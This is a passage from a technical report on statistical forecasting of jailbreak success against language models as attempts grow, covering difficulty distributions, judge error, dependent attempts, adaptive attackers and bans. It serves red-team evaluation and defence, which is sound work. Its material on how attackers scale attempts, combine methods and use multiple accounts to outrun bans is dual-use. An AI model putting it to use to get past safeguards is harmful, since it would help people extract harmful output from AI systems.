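This estimate took 3,700 responses. Ordinary sampling would have found about one success in that many. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%, from 1,900 responses. In four comparisons on open models, the average estimates agreed with ordinary sampling, but Eshra and colleagues did not check the method at much lower probabilities.

The result is the share of prompts that trigger the behaviour, in a distribution that Eshra and colleagues construct by using a second model to turn random numbers into text. It is not an elicitation probability for a fixed query. Changing the second model moved some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, and Eshra and colleagues state that the figures do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

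The methods differ in what they estimate and in the access they require:

| Method | What it estimates | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Line through the top ten scores | Highest p among many new queries | Token probabilities, or many sampled responses per query |
| Importance sampling | p for one query | Model weights |
| Weighted ensemble | p for one query | Control over partial responses; internal representations for the best version |
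| RareTrap | Share of constructed prompts that trigger a behaviour | Prompts and responses only |

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another method, which searches the model's internal activations for rare events and so also needs access to those activations.

RareTrap has not yet produced an estimate for harmful answers. Eshra and colleagues tested it on excessive length and on repetition, both of which a program can score by degree. The method needs graded scores to select the responses closest to the target from a set of 1,000. If nearly all of them are refusals with the same score, it cannot rank them, and Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias the estimate. To forecast harmful answers from a model behind an ordinary commercial interface, evaluators therefore mostly have to rely on repeated sampling.

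## How the curve can change shape beyond the measured range

A forecasting model can match every measured budget and still be wrong about larger ones, because success at large budgets depends on requests that have rarely succeeded in the data. For example, in each of two hypothetical populations, 70% of requests have a success probability of p = 0.02 per attempt. The other 30% have p = 0 in the first population, so they never succeed, and p = 0.0005 in the second, which is an average of one success in 2,000 attempts.

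| Attempts | ASR@N if the other 30% have p = 0 | ASR@N if the other 30% have p = 0.0005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 13% | 13% |
| 100 | 61% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 99.8% |

Suppose an evaluator tests 159 requests from each population with 100 attempts per request. If the hard requests have p = 0, on average about 62 requests will be unbroken and about 30 will have exactly one success. If they have p = 0.0005, the averages will be about 60 and 32. Each count varies by more than this difference of about 2 between runs by chance, so the evaluator cannot tell which population the requests came from.

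A beta-binomial fit to either set of counts forecasts about 98% success at 1,000 attempts, which is far too high for both. The fitted beta distribution predicts about 45 requests with exactly one success, but the data contain only about 30. An evaluator could tell from this mismatch that the beta shape is wrong, but not which distribution to use instead.

More attempts would distinguish the two populations in this case. Nearly all the easier requests have succeeded by 300 attempts, so between 300 and 500 the population whose hard requests have p = 0 yields almost no new successes, while the other yields about four. But if the hard requests had p = 1 in 200,000, they would still look unbreakable at 500 attempts.

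More attempts alone also do not correct a wrong shape. Kazdan and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the beta-binomial forecast for a fixed test set converges to a single value as the number of attempts grows. They note that this value may differ from the true success rate, because there may be no beta distribution that matches the difficulty of the requests in the set.

### An exponent that keeps rising

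A power law assumes that requests become rarer at a constant rate as p falls. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that they become rarer at an increasing rate, so the success curve has no fixed exponent. In this model p follows a log-normal distribution, which means that log p is normally distributed across requests. If −log p has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

1 − ASR@N ≈ the average, over ξ, of exp(−N e^(−μ+σξ)),

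where ξ is a standard normal variable and e^(−μ+σξ) is the p of one request. The mean μ describes how hard a typical request is, and σ describes how much requests differ.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, Biroli estimated μ = 4.40 and σ = 1.76 for one attack and one judge. The table shows how quickly requests become rarer as p falls under these values, with each row lowering p by a factor of 5.8.

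| p | Share of requests with a lower p | Reduction from the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2% | 50% | |
| 0.21% | 16% | 3.2 times |
| 0.036% | 2.3% | 7.0 times |
| 0.0063% | 0.13% | 17 times |

Under a power-law tail, the last column would settle at a constant. Here it keeps growing. Since the requests that matter at a budget of N are those with p near 1/N, the success curve gets steeper as N increases. At very large budgets its exponent is approximately

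(log N − μ)/σ²,

which rises without limit, though slowly. A small σ makes the rise faster, because there are fewer very hard requests to slow the attacker down.

Biroli uses a model from physics that treats a refusal as a barrier, which the language model's random choice of words sometimes crosses. The barrier's height depends on both the request and the altered prompt. When each altered prompt gets only one response, only a request's average chance of success over alterations matters, and this average has the roughly log-normal spread described above. The physics alone does not imply a log-normal spread, so Biroli assumes normal distributions for the properties of the requests and checks them against data.

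The main test used two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 400 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. Biroli fitted the model to results from 100 altered prompts per request and compared its forecasts with a separate run of 10,000 altered prompts per request. A lenient judge and a strict judge each gave a set of verdicts, and a third set counted a success only when both agreed. The table gives the average error in log10 of the failure rate for budgets between 100 and 10,000. An error of 0.3 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of two.

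| Model | Verdicts | Log-normal | Beta | Power law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3B | Lenient | 0.09 | 0.22 | 1.30 |
| Qwen 3B | Strict | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 3B | Both agree | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 7B | Lenient | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 7B | Strict | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 7B | Both agree | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The log-normal model had the smallest error in all six cases, with errors between 0.02 and 0.09. The beta model's errors ranged from 0.10 to 0.29, and the power law's from 0.15 to 1.30. On the larger Qwen model, the power law did about as well as the beta model.

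Errors on this scale can look worse than they are. If the true failure rate is 5%, an error of 0.29 puts the forecast near 10% or near 2.6%, which changes the ASR by only a few percentage points. The power law's error of 1.30 is a factor of 20, but it comes from the case where attacks succeeded most easily. The failure rate there was below 1 in 1,000 by about 300 attempts, or less than one request in a set of 400. The differences between the methods matter more for estimating how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a very high success rate.

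The test was also easier than a forecast from 100 attempts. For the fits, Biroli drew 300 responses to each of the 100 altered prompts, or 30,000 per request, three times as many as in the run being forecast. Responses to the same altered prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so they are less informative than 30,000 independent attempts, but they still provide much more information about hard requests than 100 attempts would. With the lenient judge, every request to the smaller Qwen model succeeded at least once in the data used for the fit. The results are therefore good evidence about the shape of the difficulty distribution, but weaker evidence that an evaluator with 100 responses per request could forecast as well.

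Two further checks support the log-normal shape. In the first, Biroli fitted the log-normal to a random half of the requests and forecast the failure rate of the other half. Under the two stricter sets of verdicts, its errors were 0.02 to 0.07, against 0.11 to 0.21 for the beta. The second check used another 200 requests, with budgets of up to 1,950 attempts. Under the lenient judge, the log-normal's error was 0.11, against 0.19 for the beta and 0.78 for the power law. Under the stricter verdicts, 86 and 135 of those requests remained unbroken, and all three methods were accurate to within 0.04.

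The rise in the exponent can also be measured directly, as the steepness of the failure curve at each budget. These are the values for the larger Qwen model:

| Attempts | Strict judge, measured | Strict judge, log-normal fit | Lenient judge, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| 300 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 3,000 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

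A power law fitted to the first 100 attempts implied an exponent between 0.13 and 0.28 throughout. The forecast failure rate therefore fell too slowly, which made the model look more robust than it was.

A rising exponent does not by itself rule out a power law, because the exponent also rises at small budgets under a beta distribution. At N attempts it is about αN/(N + β), which levels off at α once N is several times β. The exponent measured with the lenient judge showed no sign of levelling off. It rose by 0.14 between 100 and 300 attempts and by 0.15 between 1,000 and 3,000, whereas a beta distribution chosen to match the judge's values at 100 and 3,000 attempts would have given rises of 0.22 and 0.05.

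If the exponent usually rises in this way, forecasts with a fixed exponent will tend to be too low. This could explain why the forecasts in Feng and colleagues' test were too low, though there are other possible causes.

The log-normal tail is still an assumption beyond the data. A set of 400 requests can show whether log p looks normal down to about the hardest request in 400, but not whether the hardest one in 100,000 follows the same curve. Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and checked forecasts up to 10,000 attempts only on the two Qwen models. The main attack added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires access to the model. On the smaller Qwen model, random changes to the letters of the prompt gave the same kind of distribution, but with different μ and σ.

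Those values also depend on the strength of the attack. When Biroli halved the noise on the smaller Qwen model, σ rose from 0.54 to 1.60. An evaluator therefore has to estimate μ and σ separately for each combination of model, attack and judge.

### When one request is left

Any real test set has a hardest request, which eventually makes the average failure rate fall exponentially. For a set of m requests, at large enough budgets,

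1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − p_min)^N / m,

where p_min is the success probability of the hardest request. This phase begins at about N = 1/p_min, even if the population that the requests came from follows a power law or a log-normal curve.

The table shows the size of the effect when p is uniform on [0, 1]. It compares the failure rate over an unlimited supply of requests, which is 1/(N + 1), with the rate over 159 requests whose values of p are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. The hardest of the 159 has p = 1 in 160.

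| Attempts | Failure rate, unlimited supply | Failure rate, 159 requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.1% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.71% |
| 300 | 0.33% | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.001% |

At 1,000 attempts, the two failure rates differ by a factor of more than 80 but by only a tenth of a percentage point. The absolute gap is usually this small because the hardest request dominates the failure rate only when that rate is near or below 1/m. The change therefore has little effect on a forecast of ASR in percentage points, but an evaluator who reads the exponent from a logarithmic plot may conclude that the attack has become far more effective, when the test set simply contains no harder requests.

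Biroli observed this change to an exponential phase on the smaller Qwen model with the lenient judge. The hardest of the 400 requests succeeded about 90 times in 10,000 attempts, so the exponential phase should begin near 111 attempts. The failure curve did depart from the fitted curve, and the measured exponent jumped from about 2 to about 100. With the strict judge, five requests never succeeded in 10,000 attempts, and the change did not appear in the data. The fitted model predicted it at about 20,000 attempts.

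Biroli then drew random subsets of different sizes from the same requests. Each subset followed the fitted curve until most of the remaining failures came from its hardest request, and larger subsets followed the curve for longer. This is consistent with the exponential phase coming from the size of the set.

A single request that is much harder than the rest changes the curve more visibly. Once attacks have succeeded on every other request, the failure rate stalls at about 1/m, and it falls again only when N approaches 1/p_min. During the stall, the hard request looks the same as one on which attacks never succeed. One of Singh and Singh's problem sets had such an outlier.

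The exponential phase is real if the forecast covers only the requests tested, but it is an artefact if they stand in for a larger population, because that population contains harder requests that the set lacks. To keep the artefact out of the exponents measured for the larger Qwen model, Biroli used only budgets at which no single request accounted for more than half of the failure rate. An evaluator can make the same check with the success counts for each request.

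### Requests that never succeed

Beta and log-normal distributions both give every request some chance of success, so their forecasts approach 100% as the budget grows. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly assume that p lies strictly between 0 and 1.

The assumption that every request will succeed given enough attempts can fail for real requests. A fixed filter may block a request every time, or the model may lack the knowledge to comply. Even when a successful response is possible, it may be so improbable that no attacker will ever see it.

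The usual way to allow for this is a point mass at zero, which sets aside a share w of requests with p = 0 and lets the others follow a beta distribution:

ASR@N = (1 − w) × ASR@N for the requests that can succeed.

The success rate then levels off at 1 − w. In the population where 30% of requests have p = 0, this model can fit almost perfectly, with w = 0.3 and a beta distribution concentrated near p = 0.02, and it correctly forecasts 70% success at 10,000 attempts. In the population where those requests have p = 0.0005, it fits the counts from 100 attempts nearly as well and forecasts a little over 70%. The true rate is almost 100%, so the better-fitting model has replaced a large overestimate of attack success with a large underestimate.

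The data only loosely constrain w, because a request with no success in n attempts may have p = 0 or a positive p well below 1/n. Ignoring sampling error, w can lie anywhere between zero and the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts. Any more precise estimate depends on the shape assumed for the distribution of p among the other requests. The fit attributes to w whatever share of unbroken requests that distribution can't explain.

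The two readings can give very different forecasts on real data. By Biroli's strictest verdicts on the larger Qwen model, 43 of the 400 requests were unbroken after 10,000 attempts, a failure rate of 11%. The log-normal formula with the fitted values, μ = 6.74 and σ = 2.25, also gives 11% at that budget. At a million attempts it gives about 0.1%, so nearly all of the 43 would be broken by then. If all 43 had p = 0, the failure rate would stay at 11%. Both readings fit the measurement at 10,000 attempts, so only further attempts at those 43 requests could show which is nearer the truth.

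Adding a point mass does not always give a good fit, even inside the measured range. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined a point mass with a single beta distribution. The fit underestimated the success rate they had measured at 100 attempts, so they drew no conclusion about larger budgets.

Evaluators can repeat that check without new measurements by computing ASR@n from the fitted distribution and comparing it with the measured value. The second version of SABER anchors its forecast to the measured value, which removes the error at n but leaves any error in the exponent. Evaluators who anchor this way need to run the check first, because anchoring hides the mismatch at n that would suggest the exponent may be wrong.

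### Power-law or exponential growth under attack

The opposite of an unbreakable request is a minimum level of vulnerability that every request shares. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that the failure rate follows a power law when an attacker does not manipulate the prompt or does so only weakly. Under strong manipulation, it eventually falls exponentially. In this report's notation, their two formulas for large N are

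weak manipulation: 1 − ASR@N ≈ C N^(−b),

strong manipulation: 1 − ASR@N ≈ C N^(−b) (1 − p_min)^N.

Here p_min is the lowest success probability among all requests. Both formulas follow from one assumption, that the share of requests within a small distance of p_min is proportional to that distance raised to the power b. If p_min = 0, attacks on some requests almost never succeed, and the result is the power law. If strong manipulation raises every request's success probability to at least some positive p_min, the exponential factor dominates.

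The difference would greatly affect a forecast. In the earlier SABER example, with ASR@100 at 60% and an exponent of 0.4, the forecasts were 84% at 1,000 attempts and 94% at 10,000. If p were also at least 1 in 1,000 for every request, with the same power-law factor, the success rates would be 94% and nearly 100%. Over the first 100 attempts, this minimum would lower the failure rate by only about a tenth, and a slightly larger fitted exponent could account for most of that reduction.

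Halder and colleagues plotted log(−log ASR@N) against log N, which turns a power law into a straight line. They tested instruction-tuned models from the Llama and OLMo families with no manipulation and with two established attack methods. They report similar trends for models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and on two public test sets. Under attack, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct bent well away from a straight line, while the curve for a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed nearly straight. They conclude that the curve's shape depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

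To explain the minimum, the researchers use a mathematical model from the physics of disordered magnets. Possible responses form clusters, some of them unsafe, and manipulating the prompt shifts probability towards the unsafe ones. Some requests remain almost perfectly safe under a weak shift, but none do under a strong one. The model shows that this mechanism is possible, but it is a simplified system that generates strings made from two symbols, so it cannot establish that language models behave this way.

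Biroli's simpler explanation is that the exponential phase may come from the limited number of requests in the test set. Both explanations predict the same exponential factor, (1 − p_min)^N. They differ on whether p_min is a property of the whole population, which would remain if the test set grew, or only of the hardest request in the test set.

Comparing weak and strong manipulation doesn't show whether the whole population shares a minimum p, even when both are tested on the same requests. Strong manipulation raises p for the hardest request in the set, which lowers 1/p_min to a budget that the experiment can reach. The curve would then bend under strong manipulation and look straight under weak manipulation, whether or not the population shares a minimum. The nearly straight curve for the stronger model could also occur in either case.

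Biroli's experiment with subsets shows directly that a limited test set can produce an exponential phase, but it used random noise on one small model. It doesn't show that this happened in Halder and colleagues' data, and Biroli claims only that the reported change is consistent with this explanation. Biroli also says that the model of attack success does not describe attacks that improve a prompt step by step, and both methods that Halder and colleagues name work that way.

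Repeating one strong attack on test sets of increasing size would distinguish between the explanations. If the exponential phase comes from the size of the set, it should start at larger budgets as the set grows. If the whole population has a minimum p, the starting point should stop moving once the set is large enough to include requests near that minimum.

The sets of requests would have to differ greatly in size. With the log-normal spread that Biroli found for the larger Qwen model under the lenient judge, going from 100 requests to 400 would lower the hardest request's p by a factor of only about 2.3, and going from 100 to 10,000 would lower it by a factor of about 12. The shift would be much easier to see under a power-law tail with b = 0.5, where four times as many requests would lower the hardest request's p about 16-fold.

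A less demanding test is to measure p for each of the hardest requests. In a set of 400 with the same log-normal spread, the hardest request would typically have a p about a quarter that of the tenth hardest. If strong manipulation had created a common minimum and the set reached it, the hardest requests would have nearly equal values of p. If p were near 1 in 1,000, making 10,000 attempts at each request would yield about ten successes per request, enough to show a fourfold difference across the group.

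A person would also need to check those successes, because a judge that wrongly counts a small share of harmless responses as harmful keeps the measured p above zero for every request, even if the attack never works. Biroli found that on the 20 hardest requests, nearly all the successes counted only by the lenient judge were false.

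## Judge errors, dependent attempts and changing attackers

A judge that rarely misjudges a single response can often misjudge a whole request, because every attempt gives it another chance to make a mistake. Let f be the judge's false-positive rate, the chance that it counts an unsuccessful response as a success. Suppose an attack never works on a certain request. If the judge's errors are independent, it gets all N responses right with probability (1 − f)^N, so the chance that it wrongly counts the request as broken is

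1 − (1 − f)^N.

With f = 0.1% and N = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. A judge that mislabels one in 1,000 harmless responses would therefore produce that ASR@1,000 for a model that the attack has never broken. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar example in which a 1% error rate produces false successes on 39.5% of requests within 50 attempts.

Some attempts do work, of course. If the judge never misses a real success, an attempt goes uncounted only when it fails and the judge makes no error, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − f). Over N attempts, averaged over requests,

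judged failure rate = true failure rate × (1 − f)^N.

The table applies this, with f = 0.1%, to the earlier beta distribution (α = 0.4, β = 4) and to a set of requests on which the attack never works.

| Attempts | True ASR, beta set | Judged ASR, beta set | Judged ASR, attack never works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 40.7% | 41.3% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 76.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 96.1% | 63% |
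| 10,000 | 95.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Judge errors have little effect on the success curve until the number of attempts, N, approaches 1/f, where f is the judge's error rate. Beyond that, they dominate the curve. The factor (1 − f)^N has the same form as the exponential factor that Halder and colleagues reported under strong manipulation, so a constant error rate can be mistaken for a minimum level of vulnerability.

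A constant f also adds about fN to the measured exponent, so the added part triples when the budget triples. The exponents Biroli measured on the larger Qwen model instead rose in roughly equal steps, which suggests that a constant error rate was not the main cause of the rise.

Missed successes have a milder effect. If the judge recognizes only a share s of real successes, each per-attempt success probability p becomes sp. When p is small, N attempts scored by a judge that catches 30% of successes give about the same result as 0.3N attempts scored perfectly. This shifts the curve along the budget axis but does not change the tail exponent.

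An evaluator who checks a forecast against the same judge's verdicts at a larger budget won't detect any of this. Feng and colleagues tested SABER this way, with automated judges, so its small errors show only how well it predicted those judges' verdicts. False positives make the judged success rate rise faster than the fitted curve at large budgets, which could be one reason SABER's forecasts ran low.

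### What human audits found

Biroli hand-labelled 500 responses from the run of 10,000 attempts per request on the smaller Qwen model, without seeing the judges' verdicts. A response counted as harmful if it gave any of the requested content, even in a degraded form. Only 14% of the responses that the lenient judge flagged as successes were harmful (95% interval 9% to 23%). The share was 79% (70% to 86%) for the strict judge and 88% for responses that both judges flagged.

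A precision of 79% doesn't guarantee a low enough false-positive rate f. Weighting the audit results by how often each combination of verdicts occurred implies false-positive rates of about 3.9% for the lenient judge and 0.06% for the strict one. If the strict judge's errors were spread evenly, it would still wrongly count about 45% of never-broken requests as broken within 1,000 attempts.

The lenient judge's errors were probably not spread evenly across requests. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 labelled responses that this judge alone flagged were harmful. The judge flagged about 1.4% of all responses to those requests. At that rate, half of such requests would appear broken within 50 attempts even if the attack never worked. Most of the successes behind the exponential phase that Biroli saw under this judge were therefore probably false.

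The audit also found that 3 of the 96 responses it checked that both judges had passed were harmful. If that share held for all 3.8 million responses that both judges passed, about 120,000 of them would be harmful, roughly four times as many as among the responses the judges flagged. An estimate based on three responses is very uncertain, but correcting only the false positives could leave the success rate too low.

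How badly a judge errs depends on the attack. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues with 100 responses to each unaltered request, the 50% success rate came from a language model that applied written scoring criteria. The rate was 80% with a trained classifier and 100% with a check for refusal phrases. In their main comparison of eight attacks, one ranked first under the phrase check, with 96.0% success, and last under the language model, with 2.7%.

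*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a larger audit, with more than 6,000 human labels on responses from four open models. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, common judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Another judge had already flagged every response in the audit as harmful, so the cases were harder than those in a typical run. They are still the relevant cases for repeated attempts, because one flagged response is enough to count a request as broken. The audit found that attacks that sample heavily benefited especially from false positives.

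### False plateaus

Checking successes by hand removes false positives, but doing so after the attack has ended can introduce a different error. Hughes and colleagues stopped attacking a request as soon as their automated judge reported a success, then later reviewed every flagged response and reclassified the false ones as failures. A request whose flagged response was a false positive therefore counted as unbroken at every budget up to 10,000 attempts, even if the attack had stopped after 50. This flattened the success curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 at large budgets, and the researchers say the flattening wrongly suggested a limit to the attack.

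Suppose each attempt at every request has a p = 0.1% chance of success, and the judge's false-positive rate is also 0.1%. Then about half of the first flagged responses are false positives, whatever the budget.

| Attempts | True ASR | Judge's verdicts | Regraded after stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.5% | 18% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 86% | 43% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |

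The regraded curve levels off at 50%, but the attack would have broken nearly every request if it had continued. An evaluator could easily mistake this plateau for evidence that some requests are unbreakable.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes the same ceiling in programming, where a model submits solutions until one passes a set of tests. More sampling cannot lower the chance that an accepted solution is wrong, so it cannot raise real accuracy past a limit. If an attack stops at its first flagged response and the judge misses no real successes, the chance that this response is a real success is p/(p + f(1 − p)). With f = 0.1%, that chance is 50% for a request with p = 0.1% but only 9% for one with p = 0.01%. False positives therefore make up the largest share of flagged responses on the hardest requests, and forecasts at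 large budgets depend on those requests.

The direct remedy is to check each flagged response as it appears and resume the attack if the flag was false. Hughes and colleagues suggest this, along with using a better judge. During their runs they had already rejected flagged responses that were very short or merely restated the request, but these filters missed some false flags. Checking by hand can be manageable if f is low. With f = 0.1%, 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests would produce at most about 1,600 false flags, but with the lenient judge's 3.9% there could be about 62,000.

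If the run is already over, the evaluator can still record how many attempts each request survived. For a request whose attack stopped at a false success on attempt 50, that number is 50, not 10,000. A beta-binomial fit can count those attempts as 50 failures, provided that the false-positive rate is the same for hard and easy requests, which Biroli's audit gives some reason to doubt.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged responses per request and multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision. In the example with f = 0.1% and 1,000 attempts, requiring two flagged responses instead of one lowers the share of requests falsely counted as successes from 63% to 26%. By 10,000 attempts this hardly helps, because almost every request has at least two false flags. If the attack stopped at the first flag, multiplying by precision has the same weakness as late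 regrading, because it leaves out successes that would have come later.

### Correcting for known error rates

An evaluator who knows s and f can correct the rate at which single responses succeed. If the judge flags a share q of responses, then q = sp + f(1 − p), and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard correction for imperfect tests. It has to be applied to single responses, before ASR@N is computed, because the chance of wrongly counting a request as a success grows with N.

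The correction becomes unstable when p is small. Suppose a judge flags 0.3% of responses to a group of similar requests, with s = 80% and f = 0.2%. The corrected p is 0.125%, which implies a 71% chance of success within 1,000 attempts. If f is really 0.25%, p is 0.063% and the chance falls to 47%. Distinguishing between these two values of f requires many labelled responses. At f = 0.2%, 5,000 harmless responses would produce about ten false flags on average, but chance could easily make it seven or thirteen. Correcting the judged failure rate directly is no easier. At f = 0.1%, the evaluator has to divide that rate by 0.37 at 1,000 attempts and by 0.000045 at 10,000, where the division magnifies any error in the rate about 22,000 times.

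Another option is to estimate f together with the difficulty distribution. Biroli did this by replacing p with f + (1 − f)p in the likelihood. For the lenient judge on the smaller Qwen model, the best fit was f = 0.3%, and the fitted mean and spread of difficulty barely changed. But this method assumes the same f for every request, and the audit suggests that f differs between requests.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the material it reads, so evaluators cannot in general carry them over from one AI agent to another. It recommends auditing a random sample of the new results instead. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) left one category of attack out of its results because a limitation in its evaluator affected that category.

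Human labels can be wrong too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if a judge is calibrated on human labels, its error rates measure agreement with the labeller, including the labeller's mistakes. Asking the same automated judge again is not an independent check either, because a judge that misclassifies a response once is likely to do so again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore uses a model with correlated verdicts.

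### Attempts that repeat each other

Dependence between attempts would remain a problem even with a perfect judge. An attacker can send many different versions of a request once each, or send a few versions many times. If some versions work much better than others, repeats of one version tend to succeed or fail together.

Take a request for which 5% of versions succeed 20% of the time and the rest never do. A fresh version has an average chance of 1%. Here are three ways to spend 100 attempts:

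| Versions | Responses to each | Chance of at least one success | Equivalent number of independent attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 37% | about 45 |
| 1 | 100 | 5% | about 5 |

Biroli proves that, for any request, sampling several responses to one version is never more successful on average than sampling the same number of responses, each to a fresh version. The gap grows with the variation between versions.

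This variation is large in practice. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted altered text prompts that had already worked on GPT-4o, about 24% of the new responses were harmful, even though 100 fresh alterations had all failed for half of the requests.

Repeated responses to the same version also bias a fitted model. If two requests are equally hard but only one happens to get a good version, that one shows several successes and the other shows none. A beta-binomial fit treats this clustering as a difference in difficulty, so it puts too many requests near p = 0 and forecasts too little success for an attacker who keeps trying new versions. Near-duplicate versions cause the same error but are harder to notice. Evaluators can avoid the error from exact repeats by taking one response per version, or by modelling versions and responses separately, as Biroli does.

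The stopping rule can also create dependence. Stopping at the first success inflates the observed frequency c/n, which is why Hughes and colleagues' reordered curves started too high. Nguyen and colleagues note that a judge that ends the attack also affects which responses exist for another judge to assess. If the first judge stopped an attack on a false positive, the record lacks the later responses that a stricter judge would need to rescore it fully.

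A simpler problem is that some requests or attacks may get more attempts than others. Suppose every request has p = 1%, and an evaluator makes 10 attempts at half of them and 190 at the other half. The average is 100 attempts, but only 47% of requests succeed, compared with 63% if each gets 100. The 47% is not the ASR at 10, 100 or 190 attempts, the budgets the evaluator would naturally report. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the budgets reversed the ranking of two attacks. When the first attack got up to 25 responses per request and the second got only one, the first led by 64% to 32%. When each got at most five, the first trailed by 16% to 66%. The change also gave the first attack fewer starting points, so the budget alone may not explain the reversal.

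### Attackers who learn or switch

The forecasts in earlier sections are all for a single attack repeated unchanged. If an attacker learns from failures or changes method, p is different on later attempts, and data from the original attack can't show what it will be. Suppose p is 0.1% for the first 500 attempts and 1% for the next 500. The chance of at least one success in the 1,000 attempts is then 99.6%, but someone who knew only the exact value of p for the first 500 would forecast 63%.

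The original attack used by Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts per request to reach 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Combined with a second method, it reached the same rate in 274. After 274 attempts, the original attack alone had succeeded on only about half of the requests, so even a perfect forecast for it would have been more than 20 percentage points too low for the combined attack. A projection therefore applies only to the attack it was made for, and attackers who change methods may exceed it.

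An attacker that learns from earlier attempts does not always succeed more often on later ones. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one attack refines its prompts step by step. The first step produced 247 of its 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 and 364 of its 670 against Fable 5.1, and few new successes were appearing by the third step. The paper concludes that deeper refinement brings diminishing returns. But the same pattern would appear if easier requests succeeded early and left the harder ones for later steps, even if those steps worked as well as the first on any given request.

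The hazard is the share of still-unbroken requests that are broken at each attempt. If attempts are independent and each request has a fixed success probability p, the hazard cannot rise with more attempts, because the easier requests tend to be broken first. If it rises by more than chance would explain, something has changed, such as the attacker's skill. A falling hazard is less informative, because it is consistent both with fixed difficulty and with an attacker running out of ideas.

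### Time to first success and total computation

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, use the hazard to study attackers who adapt. They tested AI agents on 44 harmful scenarios, each in four wordings, with an automated attacker that adjusted to the agent's replies. They measured effort in strategies, each a complete plan of attack with up to ten turns of conversation. The attacker could try up to ten strategies and stopped at the first success.

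If S is the number of the first strategy that succeeds, the discovery curve is

D(s) = the chance that S is at most s.

This is ASR@N with strategies counted instead of attempts. The attacker can adapt freely within a strategy without making the count invalid. The curve's summary score is the sum of D(1) through D(10). An agent scores 6.0 if the first strategy breaks it in 60% of cases and later strategies add no more. An agent whose attack success rate climbs steadily from 6% to 60% scores 3.3, although both end at the same rate.

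Talokar and colleagues also estimate how much a factor such as language multiplies the hazard, comparing results for the same harmful goal so that differences in difficulty between goals do not distort the estimate. But they let the underlying hazard take any value at each strategy. This makes the comparison safer, but it provides no basis for predicting the hazard at the eleventh strategy. To forecast further, an evaluator would need to assume how the hazard continues, so the problem of extrapolation remains.

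Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, measure effort as total computation. This puts attacks that use many cheap attempts on the same scale as attacks that work longer on each prompt. They compared four kinds of attack and fitted success with a saturating exponential, which in its simplest form is

success = A(1 − e^(−C/C₀)),

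where C is the computation spent, A is the ceiling and C₀ sets how quickly the curve approaches it. Attacks that work by rewriting prompts were generally more efficient than those based on numerical optimization.

The formula is better suited to comparisons within the measured range than to long forecasts. When each repeated attempt uses the same amount of the budget, the formula describes a set in which a share A of requests all have the same p and the rest can never succeed. Real requests vary much more than that. Wang and colleagues found that success depended strongly on the goal, and that misinformation was usually easier to obtain than other harmful content. If the requests treated as unbreakable merely have a very small p, the fitted ceiling will be too low, as with the point mass at zero in the previous section.

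### Limits on repeated attempts

Defenders can change the curve as well. A cap of 100 attempts a day leaves ASR@10,000 as it was but makes an attacker with one account wait 100 days to get there. A ban changes the curve itself. Suppose each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability d. An attacker with one account then succeeds before being banned with probability

p / (p + d(1 − p)).

For p = 0.1% and d = 1%, this is 9%, so the success curve levels off there however many attempts the attacker had planned. Without bans, the curve would approach 100%, and at least one of 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

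The limit applies to each account, though, and an attacker may have several. With ten accounts that the defender cannot connect, the chance of success in this example rises to about 61%. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes defenders who track each user's queries and block the user once the evidence of misuse is strong enough, with the same caveat that attackers may change accounts. Against such a defence, the number of accounts an attacker can obtain may measure the budget better than the number of attempts.

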